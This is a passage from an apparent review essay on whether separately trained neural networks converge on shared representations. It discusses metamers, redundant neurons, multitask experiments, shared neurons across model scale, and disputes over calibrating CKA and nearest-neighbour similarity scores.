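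*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such differences can carry over into the text that models write. In the experiment, classifiers learned to recognise which of seven one-billion-parameter models had written a text. The models were trained with various learning rates, weight decays and seeds, and the classifiers could tell them apart even when they differed in only one of these settings. The seed had a larger effect than the learning rate or weight decay on how often models used particular words.

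A detectable difference can be tiny. Suppose the word "was" makes up 1.0 percent of one model's output and 1.1 percent of another's. After about 90,000 words, the gap is three times the sampling error, so someone counting words could tell the models apart, though no reader would notice. A classifier needs less text because it can combine many such differences.

These results rule out that training runs differ only in idle features, since idle features can't change the output. But they don't show that idiosyncratic features cause the differences in output, because two runs could have the same features and weight them slightly differently. Researchers could test this by removing the unmatched features from two runs and checking whether their outputs become more alike. If the outputs stay equally far apart, the difference comes from how the runs use the features they share.

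Comparing outputs on ordinary text can detect small effects on the training task that an ablation test might miss. It gives little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, where the task doesn't directly constrain the network.

### Inputs that one network can't tell apart

Two physically different lights, such as a pure yellow and a mixture of red and green, can look identical to a person. Such pairs are called metamers, and Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activations that a photograph produces at one stage of a network. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random noise image, keeping the network's weights fixed, until it produced nearly the same activations. The later stages process the two images alike, so the network gives them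 the same label.

The two XOR networks show why metamers are informative. In the network that adds, neither unit is active when both inputs are 0.5, so this input is a metamer of (0, 0). In the network that counts, the same input is a metamer of (1, 0) because both total 1. Each network therefore gives the same representation to a pair of inputs that the other represents differently.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten image classifiers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from the early stages well, but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained to recognise spoken words and with image networks trained without labels.

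Other models tended to recognise a network's metamers only when people did too, so people's failure to recognise these images probably doesn't come from invariances that all the networks share and humans lack. Feather and colleagues concluded that networks have "idiosyncratic invariances in addition to those required by the task".

Later work supports this interpretation. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes optimising images to match a photograph's activations in several networks, switching between networks every few steps. Metamers from the late layers of a single network remained unrecognisable, but those made for several networks could look natural with a suitable optimisation procedure. In the XOR example, (0.5, 0.5) is a metamer of (0, 0) for one network but not for the other, so matching both networks would exclude it.

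How we search for metamers also affects what we find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images from a search that doesn't follow the network's gradients and moves much further from the original photograph. When both kinds of image came from late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised those from the second search far more often than the metamers. The images that a layer treats as equivalent therefore include many that other networks recognise, along with the strange ones that Feather and colleagues found. Their experiments show that idiosyncratic invariances exist, but not what share of these images they account for.

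Metamers show which differences between inputs a layer discards, not the information it holds beyond what the task needs. A network with an idle "black" unit would have fewer metamers, because a matching image would also have to reproduce that unit's activation. So the metamer results are evidence for a broader form of the objection, that a task doesn't fully determine which differences a network discards.

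The effect of these invariances may be confined to unfamiliar inputs. Noise images that a network confidently labels as animals hardly ever occur in ordinary use, and tests on natural photographs would miss the problem. The first five image classifiers that Feather and colleagues tested included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, and these had unrecognisable late-stage metamers like the others. Mahner and colleagues' IT result has the same limit because it also rests on natural photographs.

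A network's invariances also depend on its training. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make a network mislabel it. People recognised the metamers of these networks more often than those of ordinarily trained networks, though still less often than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not make the metamers more recognisable.

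### Redundant neurons that reduce error

Redundant features are also part of a network's surplus. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that these features can make a classifier more accurate on new images. They trained wide image classifiers, then kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. Groups above a certain size still classified nearly all the training images correctly.

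| Task | Neurons in the layer | Smallest sufficient group | Groups that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones. A weighted sum of the neurons in one clone can reproduce the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining errors are nearly uncorrelated, as if each clone were a separate noisy measurement of the same features. Using more neurons averages out the noise, much as repeating a measurement does. For a group of w neurons above the critical size, the error on new images is roughly

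error(w) ≈ error∞ + c/√w,

where error∞ is the error of 20 networks of the greatest width whose predictions are averaged, and c is a constant.

Deleting half of the 512 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network would therefore leave its accuracy on the training images almost unchanged. On new images, the gap between its error and error∞ would grow by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. An ablation test on the training images would make half the layer look idle, even though those neurons reduce error on new images.

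Averaging the predictions of 20 networks from different seeds gave a lower error than the single networks had, and the gap narrowed as the networks became wider. Averaging would not have helped if the networks had given the same answers to every new image. Some of the differences between seeds therefore affect predictions on new images of a familiar kind, and they increase the error of single networks.

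In Doimo and colleagues' experiments, random groups of neurons behaved like independent copies, or clones, only when the network was trained with weight decay and reached zero error on its training images. Weight decay doesn't favour copies over a single neuron, as the two half-weight "animal" units showed. It may help clones form by removing activity that is specific to particular training images, but the experiments don't test this explanation. One network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. After another 20 passes, its larger clones had also reached zero training error, and the error on new images had fallen slightly.

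These conditions make it unlikely that every large model has such clones. A classifier trained on ImageNet, with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, mislabelled about 8 percent of its training images, and even 4,096 of its neurons could not reconstruct the rest of the layer as well as a clone would. Language models don't predict their training text perfectly either, so they may have no complete spare copies of a layer, but they could still repeat individual features. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2 might average several noisy estimates of one feature, which would be the same mechanism on a smaller scale.

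## Whether more tasks enlarge the shared part

The comparisons so far kept the tasks fixed and measured how much separately trained networks share. The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis predicts that networks share more as the number of tasks grows. This is hard to test in language models because nobody can count the tasks in a large text collection, or remove one without changing the others. Researchers therefore test it in small artificial worlds where they choose every task.

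### Seven tasks about one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built such a world from 5,075 real cities, each with two coordinates and a random number as its name. A small transformer reads lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" one character at a time and learns to predict the next character. It never receives the coordinates, so it can only infer the cities' locations from the answers. The seven tasks are to find the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle of cities, the angle that three cities form, the perimeter of a polygon, the compass direction from one city to another, whether a city lies inside the area that several others enclose, and whether two lines between cities cross.

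Park trained separate networks for each task. No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone. The networks trained on the other six tasks were accurate, but their representations were quite different. The cities formed thread-like shapes in the distance networks and a two-dimensional sheet in the angle networks. CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and even networks trained on the same task from different seeds could differ a good deal.

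Training each network on two tasks made a large difference. At the fifth of the six layers, all pairs of two-task networks scored above 0.84. Some of these pairs shared a task, so Park also took the average over only the pairs that did not, such as a network trained on distance and angle and one trained on compass direction and perimeter. In the last three layers, this average rose clearly from one task to two, then stayed near 0.85 with three. In the third layer, it was still rising at three tasks. The seed also mattered less, since networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds scored at least 0.89.

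This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the networks became more alike without having a task in common. Longer training doesn't explain it, since every network saw 42 million lines in total. But each additional task brought a million new lines, so the data also became more varied.

A linear map could already recover the cities' coordinates from most of the single-task networks, so the extra tasks do not seem to have taught the networks where the cities are. Instead, they made the coordinates more prominent. Single-task networks differ substantially in directions other than those that encode the coordinates. In a network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the activations along the directions in which they vary most shows the world map without any fitting.

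A score of 0.85 still leaves room for private content, and CKA can't tell us how much. Suppose two networks each store the map in two directions, with a variance of 1 along each. Each network also has d private directions with a variance of p, which are uncorrelated with the map and with everything in the other network. Then

CKA = 2 / (2 + dp²).

Two private directions with a variance of 0.42 each give a score of 0.85, and so do 100 private directions with a variance of 0.06 each. But private content makes up 30 percent of the total variance in the first pair of networks and 75 percent in the second.

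The score also doesn't show which features differ. Some of the missing 0.15 could be the same features in a different arrangement, as with the two pentagons. A high score also need not reflect agreement about geography. Park left out cities whose numbers begin with zero because they formed separate clusters, perhaps because a numerical answer never begins with a zero. Networks could agree on a feature like that only because they all read the same notation.

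### New cities off the map

Another of Park's experiments suggests that the unshared directions remain available even after training on all seven tasks. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. If all the tasks used one shared map, the network could learn the new positions through one task and use them in the others. Training on angles had roughly this effect. After training on distances, the network could answer questions about distances to the new cities but was no better at the other tasks. Training on distances and a second task together often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone.

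Park then fitted a linear map from the activations to the coordinates of the ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the further training had included distance questions. A network that had Atlantis in its training data from the start placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others, so the invented location did not cause the errors.

Park suggests that distance training stored the new cities in "hidden spaces", directions that the other tasks don't use and that a fitted map doesn't detect. The evidence is correlational and comes from one task in one small design, although a network twice as wide behaved similarly. If this is right, the seven tasks made the map dominant without removing the other directions, and later training could still store information in them.

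### Why different tasks can fix the same variables

Networks with no task in common can still represent things in the same way if their tasks depend on the same variables. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves this for a simple family of tasks. The world has D hidden variables, such as the ripeness and sweetness of a fruit. A network receives a series of noisy observations of these variables, possibly distorted by a fixed function that keeps different values distinguishable, and answers several yes-or-no questions. Each question has a straight boundary in the space of variables. The answer is yes if c · x > b, where x holds the true values, c is a vector of length 1, and b sets the position of the boundary.

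An optimal network gives the correct probability of a yes to every question. After t observations with noise of standard deviation σ, that probability is

P(yes) = Φ((c · μ − b)√t / σ),

where μ is the average of the observations before distortion and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate from the probability how far μ lies from the boundary. Suppose σ/√t is 0.1. One question has its boundary at x₁ = 0, and the network gives it a probability of 0.84. That corresponds to one standard deviation, so μ lies 0.1 beyond the boundary. Another has its boundary at 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0 and gets a probability of 0.977, which is two standard deviations, or 0.2. Solving the two equations gives μ = (0.1, 0.175). A network that gets both probabilities right must therefore hold both variables in its final state, whatever its design.

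The result requires several conditions:

- The boundaries must span the space of variables, which takes at least D questions. If none of the questions depends on the colour of the fruit, the theorem leaves the representation of colour open.
- The observations must be noisy. Without noise, every probability is 0 or 1 and reveals only on which side of the boundary the fruit lies.
- The network must be optimal. If it makes independent errors that average to zero, the error in the recovered variables falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve it.
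- The boundaries must be straight, or nearly straight on the scale of the noise.

With the usual S-shaped output function, a linear map can approximately recover the variables from the final state. The theorem guarantees that the variables lie along orthogonal directions only when the boundaries are random and far outnumber the variables. Vafidis and colleagues confirmed the main predictions by training several kinds of network. Transformers arranged the variables orthogonally with only about as many boundaries as variables, fewer than the theorem requires.

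Two networks can thus represent the same variables even if they have no questions in common, provided that each network's questions span the space. Park's networks fit this pattern, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover triangles and polygons. The theorem guarantees only that the final state contains the variables, so the state may also contain other things. For example, if we add a "black" unit with an outgoing weight of zero, no probability changes and every condition still holds.

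The theorem also implies that the core stops gaining variables once the questions span the space. A hundred more questions about ripeness and sweetness can make the arrangement of those two variables more regular, but only a question about something else, such as colour, adds a third. On this account, the core grows with the range of the tasks, not their number, and the rest of the representation need not shrink.

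### Recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have studied the same question in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step and can serve as models of brain circuits. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that a complex task might allow several algorithms, or it might impose so many constraints that only one remains.

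The researchers trained 400 networks on each of three timing and memory tasks. In one, the network received two pulses and then had to wait as long as the gap between them before responding. The networks performed similarly but fell into a handful of types. Some timed the gap and the wait with the same sequence of activations, and others used a separate sequence for each. When tested on intervals outside the training range, networks of different types often gave different outputs.

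Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, systematically varied task difficulty. In one of their four tasks, a memory test, the network receives occasional signals of 1 or −1 on several channels and must keep reporting the latest signal on each. With two channels it needs four stable states, one for each combination, and with three it needs eight. Adding a channel therefore amounts to adding a task. The team trained 50 networks for each condition, 3,400 in all, and stopped training each one soon after it reached a fixed error on its task.

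"Degeneracy" here means variation among networks that perform a task equally well. Huang and colleagues measured it at three levels. For dynamics, they compared how the networks' activations evolve over time, ignoring rotations. For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' recurrent weights after matching up the neurons as closely as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much the error varied between networks on trials longer than those in training.

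| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Training that changes the features more | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Wider network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Harder tasks had the same effect whether the researchers added channels, made the network remember something for longer, or gave it a second quantity to output. They think the weights diverge because a harder task pushes them further from their random starting values, so networks that start with different weights end up further apart. The divergence in weights doesn't count against the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, since different weights can produce the same activations, and the result for dynamics supports it.

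The Platonic argument, however, concerns how networks arrange their inputs, not how their activity evolves. Huang and colleagues also compared static representations, using a score based on the main directions of activity, and report that the four changes in the table did not constrain these representations in the same way as they did the dynamics. The measure of behaviour is also loose, because two networks with the same overall error can make different mistakes.

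Even when all the networks trained on a task find the same solution, the task may allow others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, with a cue indicating which. All 40 found the same solution, in which the activity moves along one of two lines of nearly stable states, one for each cue, and its position on the line records the total.

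They then trained another network on the same task with a penalty for resembling one of the original 40. The penalty applied only to activity that the output doesn't read directly, because all networks that solve the task must have similar activity in the part the output does read. The new network solved the task with oscillations. They also found alternatives for two other tasks, and some of these did better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions not included in training.

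So this task allows at least two solutions, and ordinary training kept finding the same one. The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis is about the solutions that tasks allow, but Park and Huang and colleagues measured how much the solutions found by training vary. Their networks may have become more alike because more demanding tasks allow fewer solutions, or because training more consistently finds similar ones among many. In the second case, the cause would be the simplicity bias rather than the tasks.

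Qian and Pehlevan didn't use CKA for the penalty, because a network could lower its CKA score by adding irrelevant activity, like the unused "black" unit, while keeping the old solution.

### When networks grow along with their tasks

Theiss and colleagues point out that additional tasks don't necessarily shrink the free part if the network grows too. If a task needs 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons and both numbers double, the m/d bound of Yamins and Nayebi still guarantees 30 percent, but the number of neurons outside the guarantee rises from 700 to 1,400.

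The experiments on the number and difficulty of tasks don't test this case. Park compared networks of width 128 trained on one, two or three tasks, and Huang and colleagues also used 128 neurons when they varied difficulty. Each extra task therefore took up more of a fixed capacity, and theory predicts convergence most clearly under that condition.

Huang and colleagues varied width separately, mostly between 64 and 256 neurons, and found that wider networks had more similar dynamics. This is some evidence against the idea that spare neurons develop activity unique to each network. However, the researchers had adjusted training so that wider networks changed their features as much as narrow ones. Without this adjustment, the widest networks in the multi-channel memory task changed their features less, and their dynamics became less alike.

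The result for weights is harder to interpret. The score is the distance between two weight matrices divided by the number of weights, so that networks of different sizes can be compared. Given how the weights were initialized, this score would be lower for wider networks even if neither network had been trained, so at least part of the apparent agreement probably comes from the scaling.

A better test would increase the number of tasks and the network's width together at several rates. If similarity still rose when width grew as fast as the capacity the tasks require, surplus capacity would matter less than the theory predicts.

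### Agreement as overlap

Networks may also become alike because they learn the same tasks, regardless of how many tasks each one learns. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with pictures that combine a shape, a digit and a colour. Both networks in a pair saw the same pictures, and only the labels differed. With the least overlap, one network named the shape (8 classes) and the other the digit (10 classes). With partial overlap, each network named two attributes, one of which its partner also named, such as shape and digit for one and shape and colour for the other. With full overlap, both named all three (800 classes).

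Li, Vu and colleagues also varied the overlap in tasks and training data for other image classifiers, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and small language models. In nearly all of these experiments, networks with more overlap had more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect.

In the picture experiment, though, as the overlap between tasks increased, so did the number of attributes each network learned, from one to two to three. Greater similarity could therefore come from the overlap, the number of attributes, or both. Comparing two networks that both learn only shape would help separate these effects, since their tasks overlap completely but involve only one attribute.

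Park's seven tasks all depend on the same two coordinates, so even networks trained on disjoint tasks needed the same variables. Networks trained on shape and on digit don't share the variables they need, however.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two systems represent things alike where their constraints overlap and differently where they don't, with no single best representation that all systems approach. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and has reason to care about. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it doesn't see red. For a neural network, the Umwelt depends on constraints such as its architecture, training data and objective.

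In the Anna Karenina scenario, as Bosch and colleagues read it, the parts that networks do not share are errors that a better network would lose. They regard many of these parts as adaptations instead. The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor and people have three, but human vision is not a failed version of shrimp vision. Learning to read can create a specialised region in a person's brain. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and this difference is too regular to be noise.

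Evidence from animals does little to weaken the Platonic argument, because Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that must do well at many tasks. The two accounts disagree about systems with far more data and capacity. Bosch and colleagues expect differences to remain, and they argue that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent the world as people do. They also predict that a giant model containing every Umwelt would need some way to select the information relevant to the situation, and that only parts of it would resemble any particular animal. They present both points as predictions, without evidence from large models.

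Their account also differs from the surplus-capacity objection, though both predict partial agreement. If the unshared part is an adaptation, we should be able to predict it from the constraints, but if it fills spare capacity, it may be arbitrary. Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed can help to distinguish the two, because such runs share an architecture, data and objective, and therefore an Umwelt. Any difference between them needs another explanation, such as the freedom the task leaves. Bosch and colleagues list random initialization among the sources of systematic differences between networks, but a random number isn't a constraint that a network can adapt to.

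The hypothesis is also hard to refute unless someone measures the overlap in advance. Bosch and colleagues allow that systems can agree because their constraints overlap "on a deeper structural level", as when light receptors evolved several times independently. Park's result would then count as support because the tasks shared their coordinates, but almost any other case of agreement would count too. The picture experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the overlap before training. Such an experiment would count against the hypothesis if networks with little overlap became as alike as networks with a lot.

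## Whether larger models share more

The Capacity Hypothesis predicts that larger models are more alike than smaller ones, but if the extra capacity is surplus, they could be less alike. Researchers have tested the prediction by counting neurons that recur in models of increasing size and by measuring how similar whole representations are.

### Shared neurons in models of up to 30 billion parameters

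In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, who also led the study of Rosetta neurons in vision models, and three colleagues matched neurons between four families of language models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, such as OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B, ran about 10 million tokens of text through both, and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They also matched image generators with vision models of up to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated pictures.

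Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so it needs a control. In a table of independent random scores between two networks of N neurons each, any entry is the highest in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2N − 1). Since there are N² entries, about N/2 pairs would match by chance. When the researchers shuffled one model's inputs so that its activations no longer corresponded to the other's, only about 20 to 100 pairs matched, and the number did not rise steadily with model size. There are probably fewer matches than N/2 because real neurons vary together, which makes a few of them the best match for many others. Untrained networks also had few matches and no trend.

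In trained networks, the number of shared neurons followed a power law:

shared neurons = c × N^α.

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c depends on the families compared, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With α = 0.6, the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10, while the shared fraction falls by a factor of 50^0.4, or almost 5. For example, if 4,000 of the smallest model's neurons (10 percent) had partners, about 42,000 of the largest model's neurons (2 percent) would, and the number without partners would rise from 36,000 to nearly 2 million. Retrained dictionaries showed a similar pattern, with more matching features but a smaller matching share as the dictionary grew.

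Each curve covers only three to six model sizes, so a close fit is weak evidence that the relationship is exactly a power law. There is stronger evidence that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the network. This held for neurons shared by three families at once, and it held when the researchers relaxed the matching rule to accept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's few best matches. The relaxed rule matters because larger models might keep more near-copies of each neuron, which strict one-to-one matching would miss.

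The count does not isolate the effect of the seed, because the paired models also differ in design and usually in training data. It also does not measure how good the matches are, because a pair with a modest correlation counts as much as a nearly identical one. In the earlier GPT-2 count, which used a fixed threshold, the medium model had both a smaller share and a smaller number of matches than the small model.

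DINOv3, a family of vision models, was an exception, showing no steady trend in shared neurons as model size increased, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to their statistics from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how features are distributed over neurons. If so, the growth in shared neurons depends on how developers train a model as well as on its size.

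### Why the count might grow more slowly than the network

The researchers explain the power law with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each helps to reduce the error, and assume that importance falls as a power of the rank r:

importance of feature r ∝ 1/r^β, with β greater than 1.

They define a feature's isolation score s by taking the neuron that shows the feature most cleanly and dividing the variance the feature contributes to that neuron by the variance from everything else. A neuron that mixes a feature with three others of equal strength has s = 1/3, and a neuron devoted almost entirely to one feature has a large s. In a network of N neurons, the total isolation across features is limited to an amount proportional to N, because the network's activations have limited total variance.

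The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s). The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps a lot and polishing a clean one helps little. An extra unit of isolation is therefore worth

importance / (1 + s).

At the best allocation, this value is the same for every feature that gets any isolation, because otherwise the network could gain by moving isolation from one feature to another. So 1 + s must fall with rank exactly as importance does. If r₀ is the last rank with any isolation, then

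s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond.

The sum of these scores grows as r₀^β. It must equal the budget, which is proportional to N, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature counts as shared if its isolation exceeds a fixed threshold, and the last rank at which this happens is a fixed fraction of r₀. The number of shared neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

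Suppose β is 2, the budget is one unit of isolation per neuron, and a feature counts as shared if its isolation is at least 3. If we treat the ranks as continuous, quadrupling the network has these effects:

| | 10,000 neurons | 40,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features with any isolation | 101 | 201 |
| Shared neurons | 50 | 100 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Isolation of the 50th feature | 3.1 | 15.2 |
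| Correlation between its neurons in two networks | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The correlation in the last row is s/(1 + s) if both networks isolate the feature equally well and mix it with unrelated things. A larger network thus shares more neurons, and the neurons that a smaller network already shared match better in the larger network.

Any exponent below 1 corresponds to some β above 1, so the observed exponents cannot refute the model. The researchers simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted counts, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulations. The simulations therefore show that the matching rule works as intended, but not that real networks allocate neurons this way.

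More importantly for the objection, the model assumes that the two networks have the same features and differ only in how they mix the less important ones, so it can't show that the unmatched neurons hold no private features. It also contains no surplus capacity, since features always outnumber neurons. The same power law would appear if the tasks needed about N^0.6 of a network's neurons and the rest were spare. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what the unmatched neurons are like.

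### What the shared neurons become

The model predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the others remain mixtures. For language models, the researchers calculated the cosine between each neuron's output weights and the vector of every token in the vocabulary, then the excess kurtosis of those cosines. Excess kurtosis is near zero if the cosines follow a bell curve and large if a few tokens stand out. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, its average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

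For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The proportion of neurons with a single feature rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others. As a check, they also had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

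Shared neurons are more selective than others partly because of the matching method, since a neuron that mixes many features rarely has a good partner. The change with model size is more informative. If large vision models used spare neurons for clean features of their own, the unmatched neurons should look more selective as the models grow, but GPT-5.4 judged them less selective. This is evidence against the simplest account of surplus capacity, in which each extra neuron is free to represent something private. Private features could still exist within neurons that mix several features.

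The shared neurons of larger models also respond to more specialised text. The researchers collected the 20 passages that most activated each shared neuron in Pythia and sorted them by source. The larger the model, the more code and mathematics appeared among these passages relative to their share of the text, and the less ordinary prose and conversation. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Unshared neurons showed no comparable shift. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar.

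One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds specifically to JavaScript. The researchers used it to select about 16 million tokens from a collection of code in six programming languages, and the selection almost exactly matched the collection's actual JavaScript, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unshared neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 of random selection. Further training a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the text that the shared neuron selected worked as well as training it on the labelled JavaScript.

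One neuron of each kind is weak evidence about shared neurons in general, but it adds to the earlier counts in GPT-2, where many shared neurons might recur only because every run processes the same tokens. A neuron that separates JavaScript from PHP is harder to explain that way. The shared core of larger models seems to extend to rarer parts of the data.

### Whether whole representations become more alike

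Huh and colleagues based their claim of growing agreement between models on a nearest-neighbour measure. Koepke and colleagues point out that Huh's group found only a weak trend with CKA. Later work disagrees about whether either trend is real, and much of the disagreement is about how to subtract the similarity expected by chance.

Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance, and the usual way of comparing models adds a second bias. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Deeper models therefore have more chances of a high score and can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

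*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both biases by shuffling. The researchers randomly re-paired the pictures and captions 200 times and recomputed the highest score over all layer pairs each time. They took roughly the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold t, and rescaled the real score s as

calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the 1,024 captioned pictures of Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

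Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layer pair with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small language model's best layer scores 0.30 and the highest chance level in any layer is 0.10. The calibrated score is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. In a larger model, the best layer scores 0.40, but another layer, whose activations are spread over many dimensions, has a chance level of 0.25. The calibrated score is then 0.15/0.75, or 0.20, so similarity seems to have fallen slightly. If the best layer's own chance level is still 0.10, calibrating that layer alone gives 0.33.

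They tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models. The trend in the table is the average rank correlation between CKA and language model size, where 1 means that similarity always rises with size and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
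| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. The trend survived in Pythia, where the score grew about four times as fast as the highest chance level. Shi and colleagues had wrongly predicted a clear drop for Pythia too, though the relation between score and chance level held. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families.

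Calibrating the maximum is still a sound way to test whether two models are more alike than chance, but it measures the growth of similarity poorly because the amount subtracted changes from model to model for reasons unrelated to the best-matching layers. Convergence of the overall geometry therefore remains an open question. The evidence for it isn't strong either, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant, and size, width and depth increase together within these families.

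Preparing the activations differently can also reverse the result. Like Huh and colleagues, Shi and colleagues first limited extreme activations and then scaled each representation to length 1. In the middle layer of BLOOMZ, with the average chance score subtracted, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the limit, they were −1.00 and −0.92, presumably because a few very large activations dominate the representations when they are not limited. So even the neighbour trend, which remained after calibration, depends on how the activations are prepared, at least in BLOOMZ.

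### Larger test sets

Another weakness of the neighbour trend is that a picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 may not be very near. Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures in much larger collections. In DINOv2, the average cosine between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 when the collection grew to a million. The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million.

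They explain the fall with an example. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car, for both a vision model and a language model. In a large one, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption naming the same make of car for the language model. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. When the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. On this view, the neighbourhoods that survived calibration reflect broad categories and so do not show agreement about fine detail.

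They also found that with a million pictures, stronger language models no longer agreed with DINOv2 much more than weaker ones did. Even with the original 1,024 pictures, agreement levelled off for recent models. If the hypothesis applied to fine detail, we would expect the trend to be stronger with more pictures, because more capable models should gain most where there is most left to agree on.

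Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the change of scale. If two networks place every picture slightly differently, a wide neighbourhood keeps most of its members and a narrow one loses many. They measured the overlap of ten neighbours on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Over this 64-fold increase, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The loss depends on which models are compared. The fitted slopes for other pairs imply that, over the same increase, two vision models would keep about 40 percent of their overlap, and two Pythia models that differ only in their seeds would keep about 96 percent.

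The Pythia result bears on the objection because the overlap between runs hardly fell as the neighbours got closer. It should have fallen quickly if each run had filled its spare capacity with content that separated inputs the other run placed close together. But this test would not detect private features that take similar values for similar inputs. Shi and colleagues also used only one model size, 410 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether larger models agree more across seeds.

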